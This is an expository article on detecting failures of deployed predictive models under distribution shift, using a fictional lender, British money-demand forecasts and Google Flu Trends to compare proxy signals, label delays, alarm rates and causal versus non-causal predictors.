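# Choosing proxy signals to detect failures of deployed AI models under distribution shift

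## Why deployed models are watched through proxy signals

A deployed model is a predictive model in use, such as a bank's credit score, a hospital's early-warning alert or a filter for fraudulent payments. Its developers fit it to past cases with known outcomes, and it then produces predictions for new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. Statisticians call the true outcome of a case its *label*. Once the labels are available, operators can calculate the model's error by comparing its predictions with them. Until then, they depend on *proxy signals*, which are observable quantities from which they infer something they cannot observe in time, usually the model's error. Examples include a change in the mix of applicants, a drop in the model's confidence and a rise in complaints.

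Proxy signals matter most under *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The model's original test results describe its accuracy on the old data, so they may not hold after a shift.

A fictional lender uses a model to predict whether each applicant will default or repay within twelve months. Its figures are invented, but the difficulties are common.

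### When a model counts as failing

The *risk* of a model is its average error on a given population. For the lender it is the share of forecasts that turn out wrong, and on the original test data it stood at 8%. Nobody would replace the model because the figure crept up to 8.3%. The lender therefore picks a tolerance, say one percentage point, and treats the model as failing once its risk exceeds 9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write the condition as

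$$R_T(f) > R_S(f) + \varepsilon_{tol}$$

where *f* is the model, *R_S* its risk on the source data, *R_T* its risk on the data it now receives, and *ε_tol* the tolerance. A shift that satisfies the condition is a *harmful shift*. Every other shift is benign under this definition, however big it looks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) starts from the same benchmark, the source risk.

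Setting the tolerance requires a judgement about money and harm, which US regulators leave to the banks. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies in April 2026, describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and acting on deviations beyond the bank's own performance thresholds. It sets no enforceable standard and does not cover generative AI.

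### Labels that come late, for some cases, or never

Podkopaev and Ramdas also supply a test for their condition. It places an upper confidence limit on the source risk and a lower confidence limit on the current risk, and updates the lower limit as labels arrive. It raises an alert when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. A *false alarm* is an alert raised when the risk has not risen beyond the tolerance, and the test keeps the chance of ever raising one below a level the operator chooses. The test can work with labels that arrive in delayed batches, but the alert is then delayed too.

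The lender waits a year to learn how all its loans turned out, so if the model goes wrong in January, the outcomes of that month's loans are complete only the following January. Some borrowers default within weeks, but a borrower counts as having repaid only after twelve months, so the early outcomes are all defaults. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports delays of 12 to 36 months in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in payment fraud. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built on public credit-default datasets, reproduces the delay by having the model score new applications while the labels of the most recent ones are still maturing. It ties retraining to the arrival of defaults because they carry most of the information, and a thousand matured loans at a 3% default rate include only thirty of them.

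A lender never sees whether an applicant it refused would have defaulted. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out that lenders train and evaluate their scores on accepted applicants, who only partly represent the people the model has to score. They found that inferring labels for some refused applicants had only modest potential and that correcting the evaluation was more promising. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how bad the gap can get with a small worked example. Every model in a whole range accepts only one type of applicant, and all of the accepted applicants have the same label, so the records contain no information about anyone else.

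*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that an organisation observes the outcome under only one of the decisions it could have made. Even when a lender accepts a borrower, if a high interest rate helps to push the borrower into default, the lender will not find out whether the borrower would have repaid at a lower rate.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry writing, treats label scarcity as a separate theme because nobody can compute accuracy without labels.

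### Kinds of shift, and how much harm they do

The joint distribution of an application *x* and its label *y* factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) obtains three kinds of shift by holding one of these factors fixed.

*Covariate shift* changes the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, but not *p(y | x)*. For example, the lender opens branches near a university and attracts younger applicants, but the chance of default for a given application stays the same.

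*Label shift* changes how common each label is, *p(y)*, but not *p(x | y)*. For example, a recession might raise defaults from 5% to 10% of loans while the applications of defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, an applicant who previously had a 20% chance of default would now have about a 35% chance. Label shift therefore normally changes *p(y | x)*, the probability of default given the application, as well.

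*Concept shift* is a change in that relation, *p(y | x)*. When only this relation changes, the applications look exactly as before, but applicants with the same details are now more or less likely to repay, perhaps because a new law makes it easier to avoid repaying a debt.

Real changes rarely fit just one kind of shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, but this is correct only if a given income still implies the same chance of default. If prices rise along with wages, that chance changes, so there is concept shift too. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) proposes a measure for each kind of shift, but warns that the measures cannot establish which kind caused a loss of accuracy.

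The size of a shift also doesn't determine whether the model fails. Suppose the loan model errs on 8% of applicants in both the north and the south, and the northern share of applications falls from 90% to 10%. Banks often measure such a change with the population stability index (PSI), which sums (*b* − *a*) ln(*b*/*a*) over the categories, where *a* is the old share and *b* is the new one. The PSI here is about 3.5, well above the customary alarm threshold of 0.2, but the error rate is still 8%.

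A model's error rate can rise even when the mix of applicants stays the same. Suppose one borrower in twenty drives for a delivery firm. The model predicts that all of these drivers will repay, but 8% default. After the firm cuts their pay, 38% default, which raises the overall error rate from 8% to 9.5%, above the lender's limit. The population stability index (PSI) of every field on the application form is still zero, because the form asks for last year's income, which the pay cut doesn't affect.

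Covariate shift can also do harm if it brings in more of the people for whom the model already performed poorly. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate a harmless label shift, in which one class falls from 70% to 30% of cases but the two classes are so far apart that the old dividing line still separates them.

### Where the signals come from

Operators can read a signal at several points between the application and the final outcome. The table gives one loan example for each.

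| Where operators read it | Loan example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The regional mix of this month's applicants | A change in defaults among people who look the same on paper |
| Model outputs | The share of forecasts close to the cut-off | Errors that the model makes with high confidence |
| Other models | Disagreement with a second credit model | Errors that both models share |
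| Human behaviour | Loan officers overriding more forecasts | Errors that staff do not notice |
| Early consequences | Missed first instalments | Borrowers who get into trouble later |
| Late or sampled labels | Defaults on last year's loans, or on a small random sample of applicants accepted whatever their score | Changes since those loans began, or faults too rare for the sample |

The blind spot in the first two rows is total. Solozobov ran four label-free monitors on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. Two tracked the model's scores and input fields, and two tracked its uncertainty and confidence. When he injected artificial faults, disturbing the inputs raised their PSI by as much as 1.84, but altering only the labels did not change any of the four monitors in any period. This was necessarily so, since the monitors use only the application and the model's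 output, and neither had changed. Unlabelled data alone do not determine a model's accuracy, so detecting such a fault without labels requires an assumption about the shift. The monitors also overreacted to ordinary drift, which was enough by itself to push the combined severity score to its maximum in the later years.

A model's confidence is also an unreliable signal after a concept shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses a widely used open-source method that estimates a model's performance from the model's own predicted probabilities. Those probabilities are wrong after the shift, and the estimate is typically too high.

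*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to predict a deployed model's error and uses that prediction in place of the true error. Monitors of this kind still need labelled data from an earlier period, and they work only while the pattern learned from that data holds.

### The loss as the quantity to predict

Much of the research on whether such patterns hold is about the related problem of which variables still predict an outcome, such as default or illness, when the setting changes. A setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a state or a day, is called an *environment*, though many papers say "domain".

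The variables differ in their causal relation to the outcome. A *causal parent* directly influences the outcome, as losing a job influences default. A *non-causal predictor* helps to predict the outcome without influencing it. For example, a shortage of cash can cause both a late phone bill and a loan default, but the late bill does not cause the default. An *anti-causal feature* is a non-causal predictor that is an effect of the outcome, such as a letter from a collection agency, which can inform someone who has not yet heard of the default. Non-causal predictors are especially interesting under *mis-specification*, when a model does not match the process that generates the data. If the lender's model has no information about savings, the phone bill may supply some.

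All of this applies to failures if we replace the outcome with the model's loss. The loss is the error on a single case, and the risk is the average loss. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study how well the loss can be predicted. A model that outputs probabilities already implies an estimate of its loss. If it forecasts a 10% chance of default, the implied squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. But if a group of applicants with that forecast actually defaults 30% of the time, their average squared error is 0.25, and a signal that identifies this group improves on the model's own estimate.

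Gollakota and colleagues prove that, in essence, a loss predictor can beat the model's own estimate of its loss only if the model's probabilities are off on some identifiable set of cases. The exception is a forecast of exactly 50%, where the squared error is 0.25 whatever happens. They add that outside information can help, as when a hospital has doctors' observations that the developers of an X-ray classifier never had.

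A proxy signal can reveal a failure without causing it. Complaints, for example, are an effect of errors. But the signal's relation to the loss must still hold after the shift. If complaints were associated with wrong forecasts among last year's borrowers, that association must also hold among this year's. The theorems of Gollakota and colleagues do not guarantee this, because they concern a single fixed distribution.

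Results about predicting outcomes are therefore only indirect evidence about predicting failures. For example, an experiment may show that a non-causal variable forecasts income well in a new state without showing that a similar variable would flag a model's errors there. There are at least two reasons to be careful with this inference. First, the loss depends on the model, so retraining the model changes the quantity that the signal has to predict. Second, a lender with thousands of recorded defaults may have recorded only two or three periods in which its model failed, which is very little data from which to learn a pattern.

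### How many alarms are real

A further problem is that even a good signal can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the loan model fails in 5% of weeks, and a signal fires in 80% of failing weeks and 10% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 weeks, 50 are failing and 950 are healthy. The signal fires in 40 of the failing weeks and 95 of the healthy ones, so 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are real.

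Then a harmless shift arrives, such as the move from northern to southern applicants, and the signal begins to fire in 30% of healthy weeks. That makes 285 false alarms beside the same 40 real ones, and only about 12% of alarms are real. The signal still catches four failures in five, but staff who follow it up now waste their time seven times out of eight. (Its silence remains informative. In a week without an alarm the chance that the model is failing is between 1% and 1.5% in both cases.)

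Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. If each healthy week has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, a model that stays healthy all year has a 99.6% chance of at least one. This is why Podkopaev and Ramdas control the chance of a false alarm over the whole run of checks rather than at each check.

Many operators lack the figures needed for this calculation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "detecting performance degradation and drift" and a lack of high-quality ground truth among the barriers to checking that a system still works as intended. It also identifies setting performance baselines and thresholds as a gap that needs more attention. One workshop participant asked how to detect when a model becomes stale.

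The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with more than 250 participants. It describes what practitioners and researchers find hard, mainly with generative AI. It does not measure how often degradation goes unnoticed or recommend a detector or threshold. Workshop participants raised two concerns that bear on the choice of signal. They expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys, so the responses would come from unhappy users. They also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people are under pressure to change it. For example, if a lender rewards its loan officers for overriding a model's forecasts less often, overrides will fall whether or not the forecasts have improved.

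## Economic forecasts and Google Flu Trends after sudden changes

An economist who forecasts next quarter's money supply learns the true figure a few months later, while a lender may wait a year for its labels. Economists have therefore built up a long record of models that failed after a sudden change and of crude methods that did better. Most of this record is about predicting outcomes, such as national income or the amount of money people hold. It also helps with predicting a model's failure, because a model that fails after a sudden change tends to repeat its error, which is visible to anyone who gets labels quickly.

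### When causal variables stop being the safe choice

David Hendry's *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (1997) shows when the variables that determine an outcome also forecast it best. If the model matches the process that generates the data, these causal variables give the lowest possible mean squared error. They also have the advantage in a mis-specified model, provided that the data are stationary, which means that their averages and variances stay constant over time. With stationary data, a non-causal variable helps only when it stands in for a cause that the model leaves out.

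Nobody can prove the same once the model is mis-specified and the process itself changes. Hendry's counterexample is a country whose national income depends only on the exchange rate up to a certain date and only on the interest rate afterwards. A forecaster who does not know about the switch fits a regression on both variables to all the data so far. With 80 periods before the switch and 20 after it, Hendry's approximation implies that the regression estimates the exchange rate's effect at about 64% of its old value, although the true effect is now zero, and the interest rate's effect at only about 36% of its true value. Changes in the exchange rate then cause forecast errors. Someone who simply repeats last period's income makes errors that average out to zero, even though last period's income has no influence on this period's.

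The trick works because the latest data already contain the effect of every cause. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, points out that this includes causes the economist doesn't know about and causes whose effect has just changed, and that the forecaster doesn't have to estimate anything. But the latest data also contain last period's random disturbances, which make the forecast noisier.

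Hendry designed the exchange-rate example to show that a causal variable can forecast worse than a non-causal one, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In a more general analysis, *On winning forecasting competitions in economics* (1999), he and Michael Clements found that non-causal models forecast better at short horizons when the comparison period includes time after a break.

Simple forecasting methods have a mixed record in practice. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, cite a study of the Norwegian central bank in which badly fitting extrapolations were more accurate than the bank's econometric model up to four quarters ahead, but the bank's model was more accurate at twelve quarters. They also cite a large comparison in which forecasts of no change did relatively poorly. How often causal variables are outperformed outside economics is a separate question, which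 other researchers have tested on tabular data.

### Location shifts and how forecasters adapt to them

Hendry and Clements list nine reasons forecasts go wrong, including omitted variables, inaccurate data and poor estimates. They conclude that the main reason is the *location shift*, a sudden change in the average level around which a variable moves. After such a shift, the model's forecasts remain centred on the old level, so they all miss in the same direction.

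Many economic models make this worse because they forecast a return to a built-in long-run equilibrium. If the equilibrium has moved up, the model treats the higher data as a temporary excess and forecasts a fall just as the data jump.

Forecasters have two simple ways to adapt. The first is *differencing*, which means modelling the change in a variable instead of its level. If the average of a series rises from 10 to 12 and stays there, the series of changes has a single blip of 2 and then returns to normal. The crudest version forecasts no change, so the forecast equals the last value.

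The second is *intercept correction*, in which the forecaster adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the model forecast 10 and the outcome was 12, the next forecast goes up by 2. The error of the corrected forecast is the model's new error minus its previous one, so any constant bias cancels. Critics have called this a "cheat term", which is what it looks like if the model is right, but it is justified when the model is wrong and conditions have just changed.

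A small example with invented numbers illustrates both methods. Let the outcome be

$$y_t = a + x_t + e_t$$

where *x* is a causal variable whose value the forecaster knows in advance, *e* is random noise, and both are independent over time and of each other. The variance of *x* is 0.5, the variance of *e* is 1, and both average zero. The forecaster knows *a* exactly, but then *a* jumps by 2 without warning and stays at its new level.

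One period after the jump, the causal model still forecasts with the old *a*. Its error is 2 + *e_t*, so its mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. Repeating the last value does better, because that value already includes the jump. The error is (*x_t* − *x_{t−1}*) + (*e_t* − *e_{t−1}*), and the mean squared error is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 3. The causal model with its last error added does best, because it uses *x* and the last error includes the jump. Its error is *e_t* − *e_{t−1}*, and its mean squared error is 2.

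| Mean squared error | No jump | Period of the jump | One period later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old causal model | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Repeating the last value | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Causal model plus its last error | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The middle column matters as much as the last one. No method predicts the jump, and when it happens the two adaptive methods do slightly worse than the causal model because they are noisier, so they help only after the jump.

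Adaptation therefore reduces error after a jump but increases it at other times. Adding the last error lowers squared error by 3 units in each period between the jump and the model's re-estimation, and raises it by 1 unit in each of the other periods. If re-estimation takes four periods, the total reduction is 12 units, which offsets twelve periods of needless correction. With these variances, adding the last error reduces squared error after a jump only if the jump is bigger than 1, and repeating the last value does so only if the jump is bigger than about 1.4.

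Hendry and Clements give an example in which guarding against breaks made forecasts worse. They forecast the gap between one-year and three-month Treasury bill rates up to eight quarters ahead, starting from each of 118 successive quarters beginning at the end of 1969. Correcting every forecast by the average of recent errors, and holding that correction for the whole horizon, did much worse than never correcting. No more breaks occurred after 1982, and most of the period came after that year. Correcting only when a test detected a break did slightly better than always correcting.

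### British money after the 1984 Banking Act

Clements and Hendry applied their theory to a small monetary model of the United Kingdom. In his 2005 paper, Hendry gives detailed figures for British demand for M1, a much-studied case. M1 is a narrow measure of money, mainly cash and current accounts.

Until 1984, British current accounts paid no interest, so the cost of keeping money in one was the interest it could have earned elsewhere. Economists included that outside rate in their models as a cause of the demand for money. The Banking Act of 1984 then allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. According to *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling* (Hendry and Mizon, 2000), the rate on these accounts rose from zero to near the outside rate, then about 12% a year, in roughly six quarters. The cost of holding money fell sharply, and people moved large sums into their current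 accounts. The models still used the outside rate as the cost, but that rate did not reflect the fall in cost or the movement of money.

Hendry compared several ways of forecasting quarterly growth in inflation-adjusted M1 over the 20 quarters from mid-1984 to mid-1989. Errors are in percentage points. For comparison, the old model's typical error on the data used to build it was 1.3.

| Method | Average error | Root mean squared error |
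|---|---|---|
| Old causal model, with the outside rate as the cost of holding money | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Old causal model, differenced | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Last quarter's growth, repeated | below 0.001 | 2.25 |
| Average growth over the last four quarters | −0.07 | 1.8 |
| Causal model with the cost measured correctly | 0.06 | 1.14 |
| Causal model with the cost measured correctly, differenced | 0.05 | 1.79 |

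The old model forecast a large fall in the demand for money during the largest sustained rise on record. About four fifths of its mean squared error came from a constant bias (the bias was 4.4, which squared is 19.4 out of 24.0). A forecast that repeated last quarter's growth used no economics, but cut the root mean squared error by more than half. Differencing the old model did better still, because it kept the effects of *changes* in interest rates and prices while discarding the outdated equilibrium.

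The best forecasts still came from a causal model, corrected to subtract the interest paid on current accounts from the outside rate. Its root mean squared error of 1.14 was lower than the old model's typical error before the Act. Differencing protects forecasts against sudden shifts, but it raised this model's error by a factor of about 1.6 because nothing had shifted.

Nobody could have used past accuracy to choose between the two causal models before the Act. Current accounts paid no interest, so the models were identical on all the earlier data and differed only after the law changed. Similarly, two proxy signals can match a model's error equally well throughout its history and then diverge in the first month after a shift.

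Hendry's comparison also favours the causal models somewhat, because they used the actual interest rate and inflation of the quarter they were forecasting. When the corrected model had to forecast those variables as well, its root mean squared error rose to 1.59, only slightly lower than the differenced models' errors. The corrected model also requires someone to have understood the new law.

### The last error as an alarm

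An operator can use the same persistence to detect a failure. In the invented example, the causal model's errors average zero before the jump and 2 after it. Suppose the operator sets an alarm to go off whenever the last four errors average more than 1. If the noise is normally distributed, the alarm goes off in about 2.3% of checks before the jump and about 97.7% of checks once all four errors come from after it. An alarm based on a single error, with the same threshold, goes off in 16% of checks before the jump and 84% after it.

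The jump is a concept shift, so monitors that don't use labels would miss it, as they did in Solozobov's experiment on loans. The model's recent errors are a strong signal of failure here because they are computed from labels.

They are useful only when the labels arrive quickly. If the labels in the example came twelve periods late, adding the latest known error would not correct for the jump during those twelve periods. It would only add noise, raising the mean squared error from 5 to 6. A lender can't avoid the delay by using the first few months of outcomes, because the early outcomes are all defaults and would make even a healthy model look too optimistic.

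An alarm based on the average error can also miss a failure. Suppose *a* stays the same, but the effect of *x* reverses, so that *y* = *a* − *x* + *e*. The old model's error is now −2*x* + *e*, which still averages zero, but its mean squared error has tripled from 1 to 3. An operator should therefore also track the squared error, or whatever loss defines the model's risk.

Even standard statistical tests have trouble detecting changes of this type. In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, Hendry (2000) simulated a two-variable economy for 120 periods and, halfway through, reversed the sign of almost every coefficient linking one period to the next, while keeping the averages the same. Across 1,000 simulations, the tests detected the break less than 25% of the time, even at the most favourable point. In the same kind of system, they easily detected shifts in the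 averages that were small compared with the noise.

A large recent error may also be a fluke or a mistake in the data. Hendry and Clements note that revisions to the first published figures for an economy are often large compared with the growth that forecasters are trying to predict. If the latest figure is wrong, an intercept correction carries the mistake into the next forecast. Averaging several errors reduces this risk but delays the response. In the money example, the four-quarter average had a lower root mean squared error than last quarter's growth alone, so some smoothing was worth the delay.

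### Why the best forecast may be useless for policy

Hendry still sees a use for economists' causal models. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, imagine a finance minister who receives the best available forecast, dislikes it and introduces a major new policy. If the forecast came from repeating past values, it would stay the same however drastic the policy, because the method contains no policy variables. The policy presumably has some effect, so a forecast that included that effect would be better.

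The invented example has the same feature. If a government raises *x* by 1, the outcome will rise by 1. The old causal model correctly predicts this effect even after the jump, when its forecasts are 2 too low, while repeating the last value predicts no effect. Hendry and Mizon therefore suggest taking the baseline from the adaptive method and adding the causal model's estimate of what the policy will change.

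This works only if the causal model estimates the policy's effect correctly. A location shift can leave that effect unchanged, but other changes may alter it, and Hendry's simulation suggests that these are the hard ones to detect. A causal model can therefore be worth keeping after a forecast failure, because the failure alone doesn't refute it, but someone still has to check whether it is right about the policy's effect.

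Similarly, a run of errors in one direction shows that a monitored model's forecasts are too high or too low, but the model may still be good at other tasks. A credit model that underestimates every applicant's chance of default by the same amount still ranks the applicants correctly. The lender might only need to move its cut-off. If it replaced the model with last month's default rate, it could no longer distinguish one applicant from another.

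### Google Flu Trends

The operators of Google Flu Trends had quick labels but did not use them to correct their estimates. Google launched the service in November 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from Google searches. The official figures came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects doctors' reports on the share of visits that involve flu-like illness. The CDC published these figures with a delay of one to two weeks, while Google could produce an estimate within about a day.

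Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They tested how well each of 50 million common search queries tracked the CDC figures between 2003 and 2007, then combined the best 45 into a single number, the share of all searches that matched one of them. They used a simple regression to estimate doctor visits from that share. On later, held-out data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures.

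In the terms used for credit models, a flu search is an anti-causal feature because illness causes the search. The method works only if the relation between illness and searching stays the same. That relation can change if healthy people start searching about flu or if ill people start searching differently.

The first large failure came within months. In the spring and summer of 2009, outside the normal flu season, a new strain called H1N1 caused a wave of illness that the estimates largely missed. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States during the 2009 Influenza Virus A (H1N1) Pandemic* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the estimates' correlation with the official figures fell to 0.29 during that first wave. Google revised the model in the autumn of 2009, which raised the correlation for the same months to 0.95. That figure overstates how well the revised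 model would do on new data, because Google had used data from the first wave to build it.

The revised model later erred in the opposite direction. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report that it overestimated flu by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and that in early 2013 its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's figure. It was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, compared with the roughly 54 expected if its errors were equally likely to go either way.

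Lazer and colleagues also found that one week's error helped to predict the next week's, and that the errors varied with the time of year. The link between successive errors is the persistence that follows a location shift, and it was visible before the worst of the failure. The estimates were too high in all but eight of the 108 weeks, so they must have been too high in at least 62 of the roughly 70 weeks before Christmas 2012. Anyone who compared them with the official figures as they came in would have seen more than a year of errors in the same direction.

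Lazer and colleagues projected the CDC's delayed figures forward, adjusting for the season, and obtained a mean absolute error of 0.311, against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC data predicted current flu levels better than Google Flu Trends did. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) used only the most recent official figure, repeated unchanged as the forecast, and this was also more accurate than Google Flu Trends.

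The searches still contained useful information. When Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimate with the delayed official figures, the season and Google's past error, the mean absolute error fell to 0.232, less than half that of Google Flu Trends alone. Including the past error serves the same purpose as an intercept correction.

### Why the flu estimates drifted, and how others repaired them

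Lazer and colleagues propose two main causes. The first is overfitting. Google had chosen from 50 million queries to match only 1,152 data points, so some queries were bound to fit by chance or because they followed the seasons. For example, the developers removed searches about high-school basketball, which peak in winter as flu does. Lazer and colleagues call the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". This explanation fits the 2009 failure well, because searches that follow winter would not rise with flu in spring.

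The second cause is that Google kept changing the search engine that supplied Flu Trends with its data. In 2011 it began to suggest additional search terms, and in early 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough or a fever. Both changes could increase the number of flu-related searches even if flu itself had not increased.

When Google revised the model again in October 2013, it blamed the overestimates on heavy media coverage of the 2012–13 season, which it said had led many people to search for flu. The revision added a way to dampen such spikes in searches. Lazer and colleagues accept that coverage may have played a part, but object that a scare in one season cannot explain more than two years of overestimates. This is a convincing objection to Google's explanation, but their own is harder to confirm because Google never published the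 full list of queries, so outsiders could not test how each change to the search engine had affected them.

In its 2013 revision, Google treated bad inputs as the problem and still did not use the latest official figures. In a follow-up paper, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were still too high the next season. In October 2014, Google introduced a model that used CDC data as the season progressed. Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 and offered its search data to research groups and the CDC instead.

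In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) combined the previous 52 weeks of official flu figures with data on 100 search terms. They refitted the model every week on the latest two years of data, so the weights on the search terms could adjust soon after people's search habits changed. Their method was more accurate than every earlier model based on Google searches, including Google's 2014 version.

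Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, tested a more direct repair. They trained a second model to correct Google's estimates, using those estimates and the official figures from the previous three weeks. They used the official figures available at the time, before later revisions, so the test was close to the conditions an operator would have faced. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13, when Google's estimates were least accurate. All of these repairs depend on official figures that arrive within weeks. Google had those figures from the start but didn't use them in its running estimates until 2014.

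## When a non-causal variable stands in for an unobserved cause

Google's flu estimates failed because searches about flu stopped rising and falling with flu itself. One precaution is to predict an outcome only from its causes. Statisticians have proved that this gives the lowest worst-case error under certain conditions, including that the forecaster observes every cause. When a cause is missing, a non-causal variable can supply some of the lost information, but it can also mislead, depending on what has shifted.

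Research in this area is about predicting outcomes, such as bike rentals and incomes. It also matters for predicting failure, because the same change in a model's inputs can accompany either a large rise in its error or no rise.

### The worst-case argument for causes

Researchers often describe a system with one equation per variable that computes the variable from its causal parents and random noise. A shift changes some of these equations. If the outcome's own equation doesn't change, the distribution of the outcome given all its causal parents stays the same, however much the parents themselves change. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, call a set of variables with this property an *invariant set*.

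A predictor based on an invariant set provably has the lowest worst-case error over all distributions that preserve the invariance. In a linear model, this predictor's error comes only from the outcome's own noise, so it is the same under every such distribution. Under at least one of them, the other variables contain no further information about the outcome, so no predictor can do better there.

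An invented example shows how this guarantee can reduce accuracy when the relationships between variables don't change. An outcome *Y* equals a cause *C* plus noise, and an effect *Z* equals *Y* plus more noise. The cause and both noises have variance 1. Predicting *Y* from *C* alone gives a mean squared error of 1. A regression on both variables predicts *Y* as the average of *C* and *Z*, which halves the error to 0.5. If *Z* then becomes pure noise, the regression's error rises to 1.5. If *Z* instead becomes −*Y* plus noise, the error rises to 3.5. The model that uses only *C* has an error of 1 in all three cases.

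The causal predictor can also have the lower average error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a similar model in which the strength of the link between *Y* and *Z* varies randomly around zero across environments. A regression on the pooled data then never has a lower average error than the causal predictor. If the average strength is not zero, the causal predictor has the lower average error once the strength varies enough.

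These results assume that the invariance also holds in the new environment. A forecaster can test this across the training environments, but not in advance for an environment without labels. The worst case may also be far worse than anything the model will meet. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that, in a linear setting, the causal function is the only optimal one if shifts can vary the inputs without limit in every direction. When shifts are more limited, a different function may have a lower worst-case error.

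### Finding causes by their stability

A forecaster who doesn't know which variables are causes can look for them by testing for invariance. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a method, *invariant causal prediction*. The method fits a regression on every subset of the variables and tests whether its errors have the same distribution in every environment. It then keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the forecaster observes every cause and no shift acts on the outcome directly, the true set of causes passes with high probability, so the variables that remain are very likely to be causes.

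Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more when the experimenters had knocked out other genes than when they had not, so the empty subset failed the test. Once the regression included a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing that gene passed.

This caution is more useful for finding causes than for forecasting. If all the environments are alike, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method keeps no variables and predicts the average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead choose the passing subset with the lowest validation error, even if it contains non-causal variables. The original method also keeps no variables if no subset passes, which can happen when a cause is missing from the data.

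### What a missing cause changes

Suppose the fictional lender's applicants are less likely to default if they have a steady job and if they have savings, but the lender records only the job. Among applicants with steady jobs, 4% of those with savings and 20% of those without savings default. If three quarters of them have savings, the group's default rate is 8%. If prices rise and only one quarter still have savings, the rate rises to 16%. Savings protect a borrower as much as before, so the mechanism behind default is the same, but the relation between having a job and defaulting has changed.

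Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, express this in general form. With *c* for the observed causes, *u* for the unobserved ones and *e* for the environment,

$$P_e(y \mid c) = \int P(y \mid c,u)\,P_e(u \mid c)\,du$$

The first factor inside the integral, the mechanism, stays fixed, but the second, the distribution of the missing causes, can differ between environments. The worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't cover a predictor that uses only the observed causes.

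Causal predictors often do no better in practice than regressions on every available variable, as other researchers found in sixteen prediction tasks. Zuo and Wang's explanation is that some of the non-causal variables are proxies for missing causes, as the late phone bill is for the savings information the lender lacks.

### A model with one missing cause

Zuo and Wang illustrate the explanation with a model of two equations:

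$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

The forecaster observes *C₂* and *X* but not *C₁*. The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. *X* doesn't influence *Y*, and the two are uncorrelated because the contributions of *C₁* and *C₂* to their covariance cancel. A forecaster who screened variables one at a time would therefore discard *X*. But *X* + *C₂* equals *C₁* plus noise, so the forecaster can use *X* and *C₂* together to estimate the unobserved cause.

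The causal model predicts *Y* with *C₂* alone. Its error is *C₁* + *ε_Y*, so its mean squared error is 2. The two-variable model adds its best estimate of *C₁*, which is (*X* + *C₂*)/2 because half the variance of *X* + *C₂* is noise. Its error consists of half of *C₁*, half of *ε_X* and all of *ε_Y*, so its mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5.

The table gives the errors of both models after various shifts. Both models learned their coefficients before any shift occurred.

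| Shift | Variance of *C₂* | Variance of *X* | Mean of *X* | Error of causal model | Error of two-variable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to *C₂* | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to *X* | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
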